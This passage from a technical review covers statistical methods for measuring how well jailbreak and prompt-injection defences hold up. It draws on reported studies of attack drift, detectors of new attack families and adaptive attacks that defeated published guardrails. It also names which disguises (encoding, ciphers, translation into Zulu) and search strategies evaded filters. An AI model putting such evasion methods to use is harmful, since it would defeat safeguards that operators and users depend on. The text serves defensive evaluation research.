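*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests with groups of related questions. These estimate the dependence from the results, so the tester does not have to assume a value of ρ. Reports on attacks rarely make this correction. Pratap and colleagues state that their significance tests treat prompts as independent, although their collection includes a family of related templates. They also report that a perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records, but these are 100 prompts counted 30 times each, for six models at five thresholds. No detections in 3,000 independent attacks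 would mean a true detection rate of at most about 0.1%, whereas with 100 the limit is about 3%.

Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures by AI developers and found that none described how its results depended on one another. In one of them, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can calculate a rate per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%) but not a rate per response.

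If an expert tester sends 100 messages and adjusts each to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole search as one trial. A second trial would need a different tester, or at least a fresh start that uses no information from the first.

### When no attack succeeds

A defence that stops every attack in a test may still have weaknesses. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true ASR is:

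upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would have only a 5% chance. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut that Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 1,000 independent attacks, the bound is 0.3%. With an effective sample size of 64, it is 4.6% by the formula and 4.7% by the shortcut.

Kaur warns that putting the effective sample size into this formula gives only a rough answer, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no successes. The beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own success rate, is a more careful method. The table applies both methods to 1,000 failed attacks in 20 families of 50.

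| Correlation within families (ρ) | Effective sample size | Rough upper bound | Beta-binomial upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 169 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 64 | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 22 | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The rough method overstates the bound in the middle rows, but with either method the bound depends heavily on ρ. A tester cannot estimate ρ from a test in which every attack failed, because the estimate compares the variation between families with the variation within them, and such a test has neither. The tester has to assume a value or take one from another test, such as a run of the same attacks with the defence switched off. The defence may change the correlation, so it is safer to publish the bound for several values of ρ.

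A buyer may also want to know what share of attack families can beat the defence at all. If 50 attempts are enough to reveal whether a family can, the test amounts to 20 trials with no successes, and the upper bound on that share is about 14%. This bound doesn't depend on ρ, but it assumes the 20 families are a random sample of those attackers use.

Rare failures are easy to miss. Kaur calculates that if the true attack success rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of finding no successful attacks.

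The result also means little if the attacks would have failed against a bad defence. Kaur compares the chance that a testing procedure breaks an unsafe system with the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failure to break the system cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. If both are 90%, a failure is no evidence of safety. Kaur therefore recommends running the procedure on a system known to be unsafe, and says developers almost never report such a check.

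### Families that nobody has seen

Statisticians can estimate how much of a population is missing from a sample. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the method goes back to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. Its simplest form uses the types that appear exactly once:

chance that the next observation is of an unseen type = types seen once ÷ number of observations

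If an operator collects 200 attacks and sorts them into 14 families, six of which contain only one attack, the estimated chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen family is 6 ÷ 200, or 3%. If the defence stops 97% of attacks from known families, its rate against all attacks is between 94% and 97%, depending on how many attacks from unseen families it stops.

The reasoning is that families seen only once are nearly as rare as those not seen at all. If many families have appeared only once, there are probably others that the operator has not yet seen. Related methods estimate how many new types a larger sample would contain. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's works as a sample of his vocabulary and concluded in 1976 that he probably knew at least 35,000 words that he never used in them. Such forecasts are less reliable for much larger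 samples. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the classic Good–Toulmin estimator can become unstable when the new sample is larger than the old one.

AI researchers already use these methods for other purposes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the Good–Turing estimate to facts that are missing from training data, and *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of it to estimate how many theorems a model can state but has not yet stated.

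The estimate is uncertain when samples are small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a mathematical limit on the estimate's error, which for 200 observations at 95% confidence is 36 percentage points in either direction. That is too wide to help with an estimate of 3%, but the limit covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. In a simulation by Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas with 20 equally common software defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it was below the true figure in 47% of the simulated samples, so the description holds only on average.

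Test sets break the method's assumptions more seriously, because the result then depends only on how the testers built the set. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas require a record of how often users encountered each defect, and caution against a curated list with one entry per defect. If a list has one attack per family, every family appears once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next attack is new. In the example with 20 families of 50 attacks each, no family appears only once, so the formula gives 0%.

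Attackers can make the method's estimate wrong even when the record is genuine. The method assumes that attacks are drawn independently from a population whose proportions stay the same, like the words in a finished book. But an attacker who discovers a new technique may keep it secret until a valuable target appears. That technique would not have been counted even once, yet it could account for most of the next week's attacks. The same is true of a technique that nobody has invented yet. The 3% in the example is therefore a valid estimate only if people keep choosing attacks as they did before.

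### The best of many records

People usually compare several defences and choose the one with the best record, which probably benefited from luck.

Suppose that 20 defences each stop 90% of attacks in the long run, and a tester tries each on a separate random sample of 100 attacks. Their scores will differ by chance, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 95%, and it will be 96% or higher in 38% of such comparisons. A buyer who picks the top-scoring defence may expect 5% of attacks to get through, but in the long run 10% will.

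James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as each test gets larger. Correlation between attacks in the same family makes it worse. If each sample of 100 attacks contained ten families of ten with ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the scores would almost double. Testing all the defences on the same 100 attacks would reduce the effect, because an easy sample would then raise every score.

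Researchers looking for the strongest attack may be unable to identify it from their tests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal found that the best of 36 variants of one attack succeeded on 81% of requests, compared with an average of 16%. With 100 requests per variant, chance cannot explain a gap that large, so most of the differences between variants are real. But the second-best variant succeeded on 80%, so the experiment cannot show which of the two is stronger.

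The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on attacks that weren't used to choose it. In the example, its expected score is then 90%. For the MLCommons benchmark, the researchers chose each attack's settings using about 15 development requests and measured the results on other requests, so lucky scores on the development requests did not count towards the results.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on three models, and one of those, Qwen2.5-7B, was among the eight systems they later compared. A version of the same model had also helped write the prompts for one attack. The researchers acknowledge that these overlaps may have made Qwen2.5-7B look more vulnerable to jailbreaks than it is.

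### Adjusting small records towards the average

When a new test isn't possible, a statistician can combine each defence's record with what is known about similar defences. This is called shrinkage because it pulls extreme scores towards the average. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made it well known in the 1970s by using baseball players' first 45 times at bat to predict their batting averages for the rest of the season.

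For a share of attacks stopped, the usual starting point is a Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about an unknown proportion by means of two numbers, *a* and *b*. After a test, the new estimate is:

estimated share stopped = (*a* + attacks stopped) ÷ (*a* + *b* + attacks tested)

The two numbers are equivalent to the results of an earlier test in which the defence stopped *a* attacks and missed *b*. If comparable defences stop about 80% of attacks on average, and their true rates vary moderately, one might choose *a* = 8 and *b* = 2.

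| Record | Raw share stopped | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 908 ÷ 1,010 = 89.9% |

The estimate from the small record moves halfway to the average, while the estimate from the large one hardly changes. But if the 1,000 attacks in the large record came from the 20 families described earlier and counted as only 64 independent attacks, its estimate would fall to about 88.6%.

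A statistician can use the records to choose *a* and *b*. In the example of 20 equal defences, the scores vary only as much as they would by chance. The statistician would conclude that the defences hardly differ and choose large values for *a* and *b*, which would bring the winner's 95% back close to 90%. With only two or three defences, the records would help little, and the result would depend mostly on the statistician's judgement.

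Shrinkage can also underrate an exceptional defence. For example, a strict limit on what an agent can do may work far better than any filter, but averaging its interception rate with those of filters would understate its protection until it had a long record of its own.

Shrinkage corrects for luck but not for errors that all the records share. If every tester used the same old public attacks, or the same judge that misses successful attacks, the group average is wrong too. Suppose the filters in a group stop, on average, 90% of the attacks in a public collection but only 50% of those that people now send. Shrinkage would pull each filter's estimate towards 90%. A larger test on the same collection would make the estimates more precise but no closer to 50%.

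## How rates change as the mix of attacks changes over time

A defence's interception rate can fall by a quarter when a kind of attack it handles badly becomes more common, even if nobody alters the defence and no attacker studies it. People may take up such an attack because a website recommends it or because it worked on another system. The next section covers the further changes caused by attackers who respond to the defence itself.

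### The overall rate as a weighted sum

An overall rate is an average of the rates for the separate attack families, weighted by how common each family is. If *w* is a family's share of the attacks and *r* is the share of that family that the defence stops, then for *k* families:

overall rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ

Suppose a filter meets three families of attack, all of which would succeed without it.

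| Family | Share stopped | Share of attacks last year | Share of attacks this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 80% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 18% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 2% | 40% |
| Overall rate | | 96.2% | 72.7% |

Last year's rate is 0.80 × 99% + 0.18 × 90% + 0.02 × 40%, or 96.2%. This year's mix gives 72.7%, although the filter still stops the same share of each family. Out of every 1,000 attacks, 273 now succeed, up from 38. Family C accounts for 240 of the 273. Last year it accounted for 12 of the 38, fewer than family B, so the company had little reason to look for a remedy.

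An interception rate depends on the mix of attacks that would have succeeded without the defence, so it can change when the developer improves the model behind the filter. If last year's model had refused every attack in family A by itself, the filter would have had only families B and C left to intercept, and its rate would have been 85%. The system would still have been safer, with 30 successes per 1,000 attacks instead of 38.

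Suppose that a fifth of attacks come from a family that nobody has tested, while the rest keep this year's mix. The known families contribute 0.8 × 72.7%, or about 58 percentage points. The unknown family adds between 0 and 20 points, so the overall rate is between about 58% and 78%. More tests on A, B and C would not narrow this range, because its width equals the unknown family's share of attacks.

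### Reweighting an old record

A company that knows the new mix can update its rate without running any new attacks. It counts each past attack more or less heavily, using this weight:

weight = the family's share of attacks now ÷ its share in the old record

If last year's record contains 800 attacks from A, 180 from B and 20 from C, each attack from A now counts 0.375 times, each from B about 1.7 times and each from C 20 times. The weighted rate is 72.7%, as in the table, but it depends heavily on the 20 attacks from C, of which the filter stopped eight. If the attacks within each family are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 81%, compared with 95% to 97% for last year's rate.

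Reweighting fails when an attack family is missing from the old record. The family's old share is zero, so the formula would divide by zero, and there are no past results to reweight. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that reweighting methods need an estimable ratio between the new and old distributions. They do not assume that such a ratio exists for an unseen attack method.

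The company also has to know the new mix. If its log contains only blocked attacks, family C will appear to make up 22% of attacks instead of 40%, because the filter misses most of that family. Reweighting with the logged shares would give an interception rate of 83% instead of 73%.

### One guardrail against ten jailbreak methods

A real guardrail can perform as unevenly as the invented filter. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,879 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with each of ten jailbreak methods applied. The guardrail flagged 81.64% of the plain requests but only 57.48% of the 18,790 jailbreak prompts. The rate for OpenAI's moderation service fell from 76.64% to 39.19%.

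The 57.48% figure is an equally weighted average across the ten methods. Three of them disguise the request by encoding it, enciphering it or translating it into Zulu, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.55%, 4.84% and 32.73% of those prompts. The other seven must average about 76%, not far below the rate for plain requests, so the three disguises account for about 19 points of the 24-point drop.

The same guardrail would have a very different rate with a different mix of attacks. It would flag about 75% of all prompts if the three disguises made up 3% of attacks instead of 30%, and about 39% if they made up 60%.

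Yang and colleagues call their measure a defence success rate, but it is a detection rate, because they did not test which prompts would have worked on a model. Some of the disguised requests that the guardrail missed may have been too garbled for a model to answer. Their own guardrail reverses the same three disguises before checking a prompt, and was trained on examples of all ten methods. It flagged 94.05% of the jailbreak prompts, which is good evidence of how well it detects those ten methods, but not of how well it would detect new ones.

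### Jailbreaks from February to December 2023

Researchers need dated attacks to measure how quickly a real mix changes. Most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, according to the review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), and a single snapshot cannot show drift however researchers divide it. The review also warns against training a detector on samples newer than the test samples, because the detector then learns from information it would not have had in real use.

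*JailbreaksOverTime*, which Piet, Huang and colleagues published in April 2025, provides a dataset of 3,900 chatbot jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, with dates from February to December 2023. The harmless requests come from a collection of real conversations. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers checked and relabelled them.

The other 3,000 attacks were simulated from real votes. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreaks from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and drew ten for each day. Half the time, a jailbreak's chance of being drawn depended on its total votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known. Otherwise it depended on how fast its votes were rising, to imitate people who follow the latest trends. They paired each draw with a different harmful request. Most of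 the drift in the data therefore depends on assumptions about how people choose jailbreaks. The 3,000 attacks are also far less varied than 3,000 separately written ones would be, because they reuse the same 76 jailbreaks.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of data and tested it, unchanged, on the following nine months. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% by the last month. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests would have reduced that final share to 2.5%.

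#### Retraining on the detector's own labels

The researchers then retrained the detector each week on its own labels for the requests it had received, together with the earlier data. Over the whole period, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, against 4.2% for the unchanged detector, both at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels every week did no better. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector could recognise most of the new ones and be retrained on them before they changed further.

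Retraining the detector on its own labels worked less well when people had labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month. The retrained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.5% with retraining every two months, the latter no better than not retraining at all. With correct labels, it missed 0.4% or less in both cases. In a design that needed less compute because it retrained only the last part of the model, using the detector's own labels gave slightly worse results than not retraining.

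#### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Self-training cannot be expected to cope with a sudden change, so Piet and colleagues also built active monitoring, which examines only requests that have drawn a harmful answer. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, and the system tries the jailbreak on ten other harmful requests. If the answers show at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the jailbreak as general-purpose.

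On the 2023 data, active monitoring found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a 1% false positive rate. The researchers then tried two automated attacks that were not in the dataset.

| Attack missing from the data | Successful prompts found by active monitoring | Successful prompts found by the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 79% | 14% |

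The retrained detector had caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in the dataset, so a change of attack family reduced detection far more than nine months of gradual drift. Active monitoring did better, but it can start only after the model has produced a harmful answer. It intercepts an attack only if the operator holds back the answer until the check is complete. Otherwise, it warns the operator about new methods.

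Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. They include only jailbreaks that are single messages written by people and that work with many different requests. The rise to 5.5% therefore measures how much a detector worsens over time when nobody is targeting it. All the attacks date from 2023, and the mix may change at a different speed today.

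### Longer records from other fields

Other areas of computer security have dated records that cover more years. *Moirae* (2026), a study of malicious Android apps, tested older detectors trained on samples collected between 2011 and 2016. One detector's accuracy fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. Malware writers often try to evade detectors, so ordinary drift may not explain the whole decline.

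Detection rates can rise and fall as the mix of attacks changes. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) compares tools that search for malicious code in shared JavaScript packages, using 6,149 packages with known dates. The detection rate of one tool, GENIE, varied by 68 percentage points over time. It was high when the most common attacks matched the tool's rules and fell sharply when they did not. A company that measured GENIE in a good period would have recorded a high rate that depended on which attacks were common at the time.

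### How much attackers copy

If attackers mostly reused old attacks, a rate measured on old attacks would remain useful for longer. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies copying in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players wrote instructions for a language model that guarded a virtual bank account. Players attacked each other's accounts with prompt injections and could read every attack made against their own account. The study covers all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024, including players' tests of their own defences.

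Chen and colleagues worked out whether the attacker could have copied the text used in each of 300,092 attacks on other players. The table leaves out very short texts and attacks that only used a stolen access code.

| Origin of the text | Share of attacks | Share of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker had earlier received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Attacker had earlier received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
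| Others had used it, but the attacker had not received it | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Attacker was the first to use it | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |

At least 37% of the successful attacks used a text that another player had already used, identical except for capitalisation and spacing. A defence that stored every earlier text in the game could have blocked these by simple comparison. But in almost half of the successes, the attacker was the first to use the text. A record of past attacks helps against these only if the defence also detects texts that are not in the record.

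An attack with new text may still use a known method. Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical texts, then had an assistant compare pairs that narrowly missed being grouped together. In 73% of those pairs, both texts used the same technique. The table therefore doesn't directly show how many attacks came from families that were new to defenders.

Copying also shifts the mix towards attacks that work. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten their own defence, but only 0.7% of those that had failed. Most of the reuse of successful attacks happened within a day. This shift happens even though the person copying an attack may know nothing about the next target's defence. In the earlier example, copying would increase family C's share of attacks and reduce family A's.

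The overall success rate can change a lot even if nobody invents a new attack. The attacks in the table succeeded 6.3% of the time on average. If the share that players had copied from attacks they received earlier rose from 8.9% to 30%, and nothing else about the attacks changed, the average would rise to about 8.6%. A tester who still relied on the 6.3% figure would underestimate the number of successes by more than a quarter.

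Defenders learned from the same records. When an attack succeeded and the account's owner returned within a week, the owner changed the defence in 78% of cases. The success rate of later attacks from the same group of near-copies then fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that owner than against other players (203 cases, 95% interval 13 to 36 points). An interception rate recorded before such a repair would therefore be too low for that group of attacks.

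Players competed for virtual money, and the models protecting their accounts date from 2023. The game also gave working attacks directly to people who had a reason to reuse them. People who attack a company's chatbot usually have to find each other's methods on forums, so they may copy them more slowly.

### Testing on a family left out

Testers can simulate the arrival of a new family of attacks by withholding a known one. They develop the defence using all the other families, test it on the withheld one, and repeat this for each family. The withheld family must not be used to train the defence or to choose its settings or threshold, since any of these could adapt the defence to that family.

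*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector missed 1.7% of jailbreaks when it had trained on every type.

| Type of jailbreak left out of training | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Claiming that the model is a superior one | 0% |
| Claiming special access rights | 0% |
| Simulating a jailbreak | 4% |
| Playing a character | 4% |
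| Appealing to ethics | 8% |

The first three types in the table are closely related, so when one was withheld, the detector still trained on similar jailbreaks. Hawkins and colleagues consider the appeal to ethics the most distinct of the five, and the detector missed it most often. They sorted most of the jailbreaks into types with a program that was just over 80% accurate, so some examples of a withheld type may have remained in the training data under another label. This would make the detector look better at recognising new types than it is.

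Other tests have given even better results. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rejected 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests without any jailbreaks, and 96.58% after two families of jailbreaks were added to the training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector of attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. It found an average of 99.98% of the attacks in each withheld family, with no false positives. These defences had apparently learned something the families had in common. But that feature may be a by-product of how researchers collect attacks, and a new attack outside the laboratory might lack it.

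#### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looked for such by-products by withholding whole datasets instead of families. The study used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained detectors on the internal activity of language models. A detector for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset withheld from training. The chance that it would rate a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a harmful one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

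The detectors had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Six of the collections contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a detector could often classify a prompt correctly from the style of its collection. Fomin found that a separate program could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Giving some training examples more weight did not close the gap. This weighting is meant to improve the detector, whereas the reweighting described earlier only updates the detector's interception rate.

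The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a working filter needs one, and a threshold that works on known attacks may not work on a new family of attacks. *Confidently Wrong* describes a stricter procedure in which testers fix a single threshold with a low false positive rate and remove duplicates across datasets before withholding one dataset at a time.

Withholding a family of attacks can change which defence looks better. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) proposes a detector that watches for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. When the researchers chose its threshold using only the other families, it lost its advantage over an older filter at the standard setting. Its average F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, were 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51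 for the older filter. The comparison slightly favoured the older filter because the researchers used whichever version of it did best in each test.

#### Narrowing the range for an unknown family

Results for withheld families can narrow the range given earlier for the overall rate. Suppose the filter stopped between 30% and 85% of the attacks in each withheld family. If a new family makes up a fifth of attacks and the filter's rate against it falls within the same limits, the overall rate lies between 64% and 75%, instead of between 58% and 78%.

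That calculation assumes that the new family is no harder to stop than the hardest withheld one, which no test on known families can establish. The designers of the defence have usually read about all the withheld families, so the defence may handle them better than a new one. The result also depends on how the testers divide attacks into families. If they split one family into two and withhold only one half, the other half helps the defence to recognise it.

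### An alarm for attacks that no known method explains

An operator who cannot measure the interception rate for a new family of attacks may still be able to notice that one has arrived. Qian and colleagues designed a detector called Persist-3 for this purpose in October 2026. It checks whether a series of attack prompts could have come from any of the attack methods the operator already knows, but does not judge whether a prompt is harmful.

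The detector uses the target model's internal activity while the model reads a prompt. For each known method, the operator keeps a set of calibration prompts and measures how far each one lies from the centre of that method's prompts. A new prompt then receives a separate *p*-value for each method:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far from the centre) ÷ (1 + number of calibration prompts)

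If four of 99 calibration prompts lie at least as far out as the new prompt, *p* is (4 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.05, and the prompt would be unusual for that method. Statisticians call this a conformal *p*-value. It assumes only that the calibration prompts and new prompts from the same method are comparable, whatever the shape of the distribution.

One unusual prompt proves little, so Persist-3 collects evidence over several:

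1. It converts each *p*-value into −log *p*, which is larger for more unusual prompts.
2. For each known method, it averages this number over the last ten prompts.
3. It takes the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the method that explains the recent prompts best.
4. It raises an alarm if the lowest average reaches a threshold three times in a row.

In the main experiment the threshold was 2.556, equivalent to a typical *p*-value of about 0.08. Taking the lowest average keeps the detector from raising an alarm merely because an attacker switches from one known method to another, since once the last ten prompts all come from the second method, they fit that method.

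#### How often it noticed a new method

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods on four models and treated each method in turn as unknown. Each test stream contained 1,000 attack prompts and switched from a known method to the unknown one halfway through. They chose the thresholds using only the known methods.

Persist-3 raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8% of the streams. SR-DKW, a rival detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, did so in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that used a single known method throughout. Persist-3 therefore missed the unknown method more than half the time, even with 500 prompts from it. Its advantage is that earlier prompts no longer affect its decision after 12 prompts from a new method. The confidence intervals are wide (34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW), partly because the experiment included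 only eleven methods.

The detectors can miss a new method because its prompts look like those of a known one. Across the eleven methods, distance to the nearest known method correlated at 0.98 with Persist-3's detection rate. Qian and colleagues calculated this distance from the same scores that the detector uses, so a strong correlation is unsurprising. A missed method may be similar enough to a known one that the old interception rate still applies. The scores cannot establish this, because they measure how typical a prompt is, not whether it succeeds.

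#### The extra work

In another experiment, Qian and colleagues added the detectors to two existing guardrails, MTK and Prompt Guard 2. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review. The test counted only attacks that had originally succeeded against the model, so the results are interception rates if the review stops every harmful answer.

| System | Interception rate | Extra prompts sent to review |
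|---|---|---|
| MTK alone | 39.7% | – |
| MTK with Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% |
| MTK with SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | – |
| Prompt Guard 2 with Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 with SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% |

For every 100 extra prompts the system reviewed, it stopped five to eight more attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. When the stream switched only between known attack methods, the share of prompts the system blocked or reviewed rose by at most 1.7 percentage points.

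The burden in ordinary use could be much larger, because the streams contained no harmless requests. An operator would first have to separate the attacks from everything else, or harmless requests might set off the alarm because they are unlike any known attack. The streams also used one attack method at a time. Qian and colleagues point out that ten prompts from two known methods may fit neither, and so cause a false alarm. A public system receives many methods at once, so its operator would probably have to track each account separately to get streams like the experiment's.

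## How rates change when attackers adapt to the defence

The attacks in the previous section changed over time, but nobody changed them to beat a particular defence. An attacker who targets one defence can discard the attacks that fail and keep the few that work. The defence's past interception rate is then a poor guide to whether the next attack will get through.

### The average and the worst case

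Let *s*(*a*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds against a defended system. A test with *n* fixed attacks measures an average:

average ASR = (*s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + … + *s*(*a*ₙ)) ÷ *n*

A determined attacker needs only one attack that works, so what matters is the best one they can find with their time, money and access:

worst-case ASR = the largest *s*(*a*) among all the attacks the attacker can find

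If the attacker could also have used the tested attacks, the worst-case attack success rate (ASR) is at least as high as the average, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The worst case can be far higher. The filter that stopped 970 of 1,000 attacks had an average ASR of 3%, but if one of the 30 attacks that got through works every time, the worst case is 100%. Even if the filter had stopped all 1,000, the next attack might succeed every time.

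An adaptive test searches for attacks against the defence and reports how often they succeed. The result is usually closer to the worst case, but it is still a lower limit on how often attacks can succeed, because a longer or cleverer search might find better ones.

The interception rate can rise or fall when attackers search for stronger attacks, because the search also finds attacks that work better on the undefended system. For example, fixed attacks might succeed 30% of the time without a defence and 15% with it, while searched attacks succeed 100% of the time without it and 50% with it. The interception rate is 50% for both, although searched attacks get through the defence more than three times as often. To find out whether attackers have learned to evade a defence, a tester has to run the search both with and without it.

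### The precedent of image classifiers

The same problem arose earlier in image-recognition programs, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture slightly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo* that many defences for these programs did well against fixed attacks but failed in 2018, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks to them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks, so a developer's own adaptive test can evidently be too weak.

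Language models are harder to test than image models because no standard program can be trusted to find the worst case. Nasr and colleagues point out that standard programs needing little computation broke image defences more reliably than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less dependable, and human experts still often do better.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

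In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive tests of twelve published defences. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, whose access varied by test from seeing only the system's output to knowing the model's internal workings. One of their automated attacks could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, and against filters it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring program.

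| Kind of defence | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | ASR of 95% or more for each |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | ASR of 96% for MetaSecAlign and 100% for the others |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | ASR of 71% for PIGuard and 90% or more for the others |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | ASR of 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel bypassed in every case |

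The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. Without that knowledge, the search still reached 76%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the defences. They followed the test in each defence's original paper, so the tasks, the models and the definition of success differ. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model output a particular phrase.

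MetaSecAlign, a retrained version of Llama-3.3 70B, has the clearest before-and-after record. Its developers had reported an ASR of 2% on a fixed set of injections. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they ran fixed attacks themselves, and 96% with their search. The original Llama model had an ASR of 35% under the fixed attacks and 100% under the search. The retraining therefore had an interception rate of about 86% against fixed attacks and 4% against attacks found by the search.

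The same calculation is possible for several defences on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, excluding scenarios where the search never succeeded.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Interception rate, fixed attack | Interception rate, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | – | – | 13 |
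| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 7% | 1% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 30% | 5% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 13% | 6% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 7% | 10% | 22 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 100% | 11% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 100% | 29% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, and their interception rates fell the most when attackers adapted. The rates for Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor could not fall much, because on this model those defences hardly stopped the fixed attack. These rates are based on about 80 scenarios, so differences of a few points mean little.

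On a second model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, so any defence tested against it would have recorded an ASR of 0% without intercepting anything. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Spotlighting's interception rate against the search was therefore about 37% on GPT-5 Mini, compared with 1% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to bring high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

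### What human attackers achieved

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search had also tried, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

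For five of the defences, participants attacked the same model on the same task with and without the defence. MELON did best of the five. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% succeeded with it, an interception rate of 96% per attempt. Participants still achieved the goal, so a company worried about one determined attacker would find little reassurance in the 96%.

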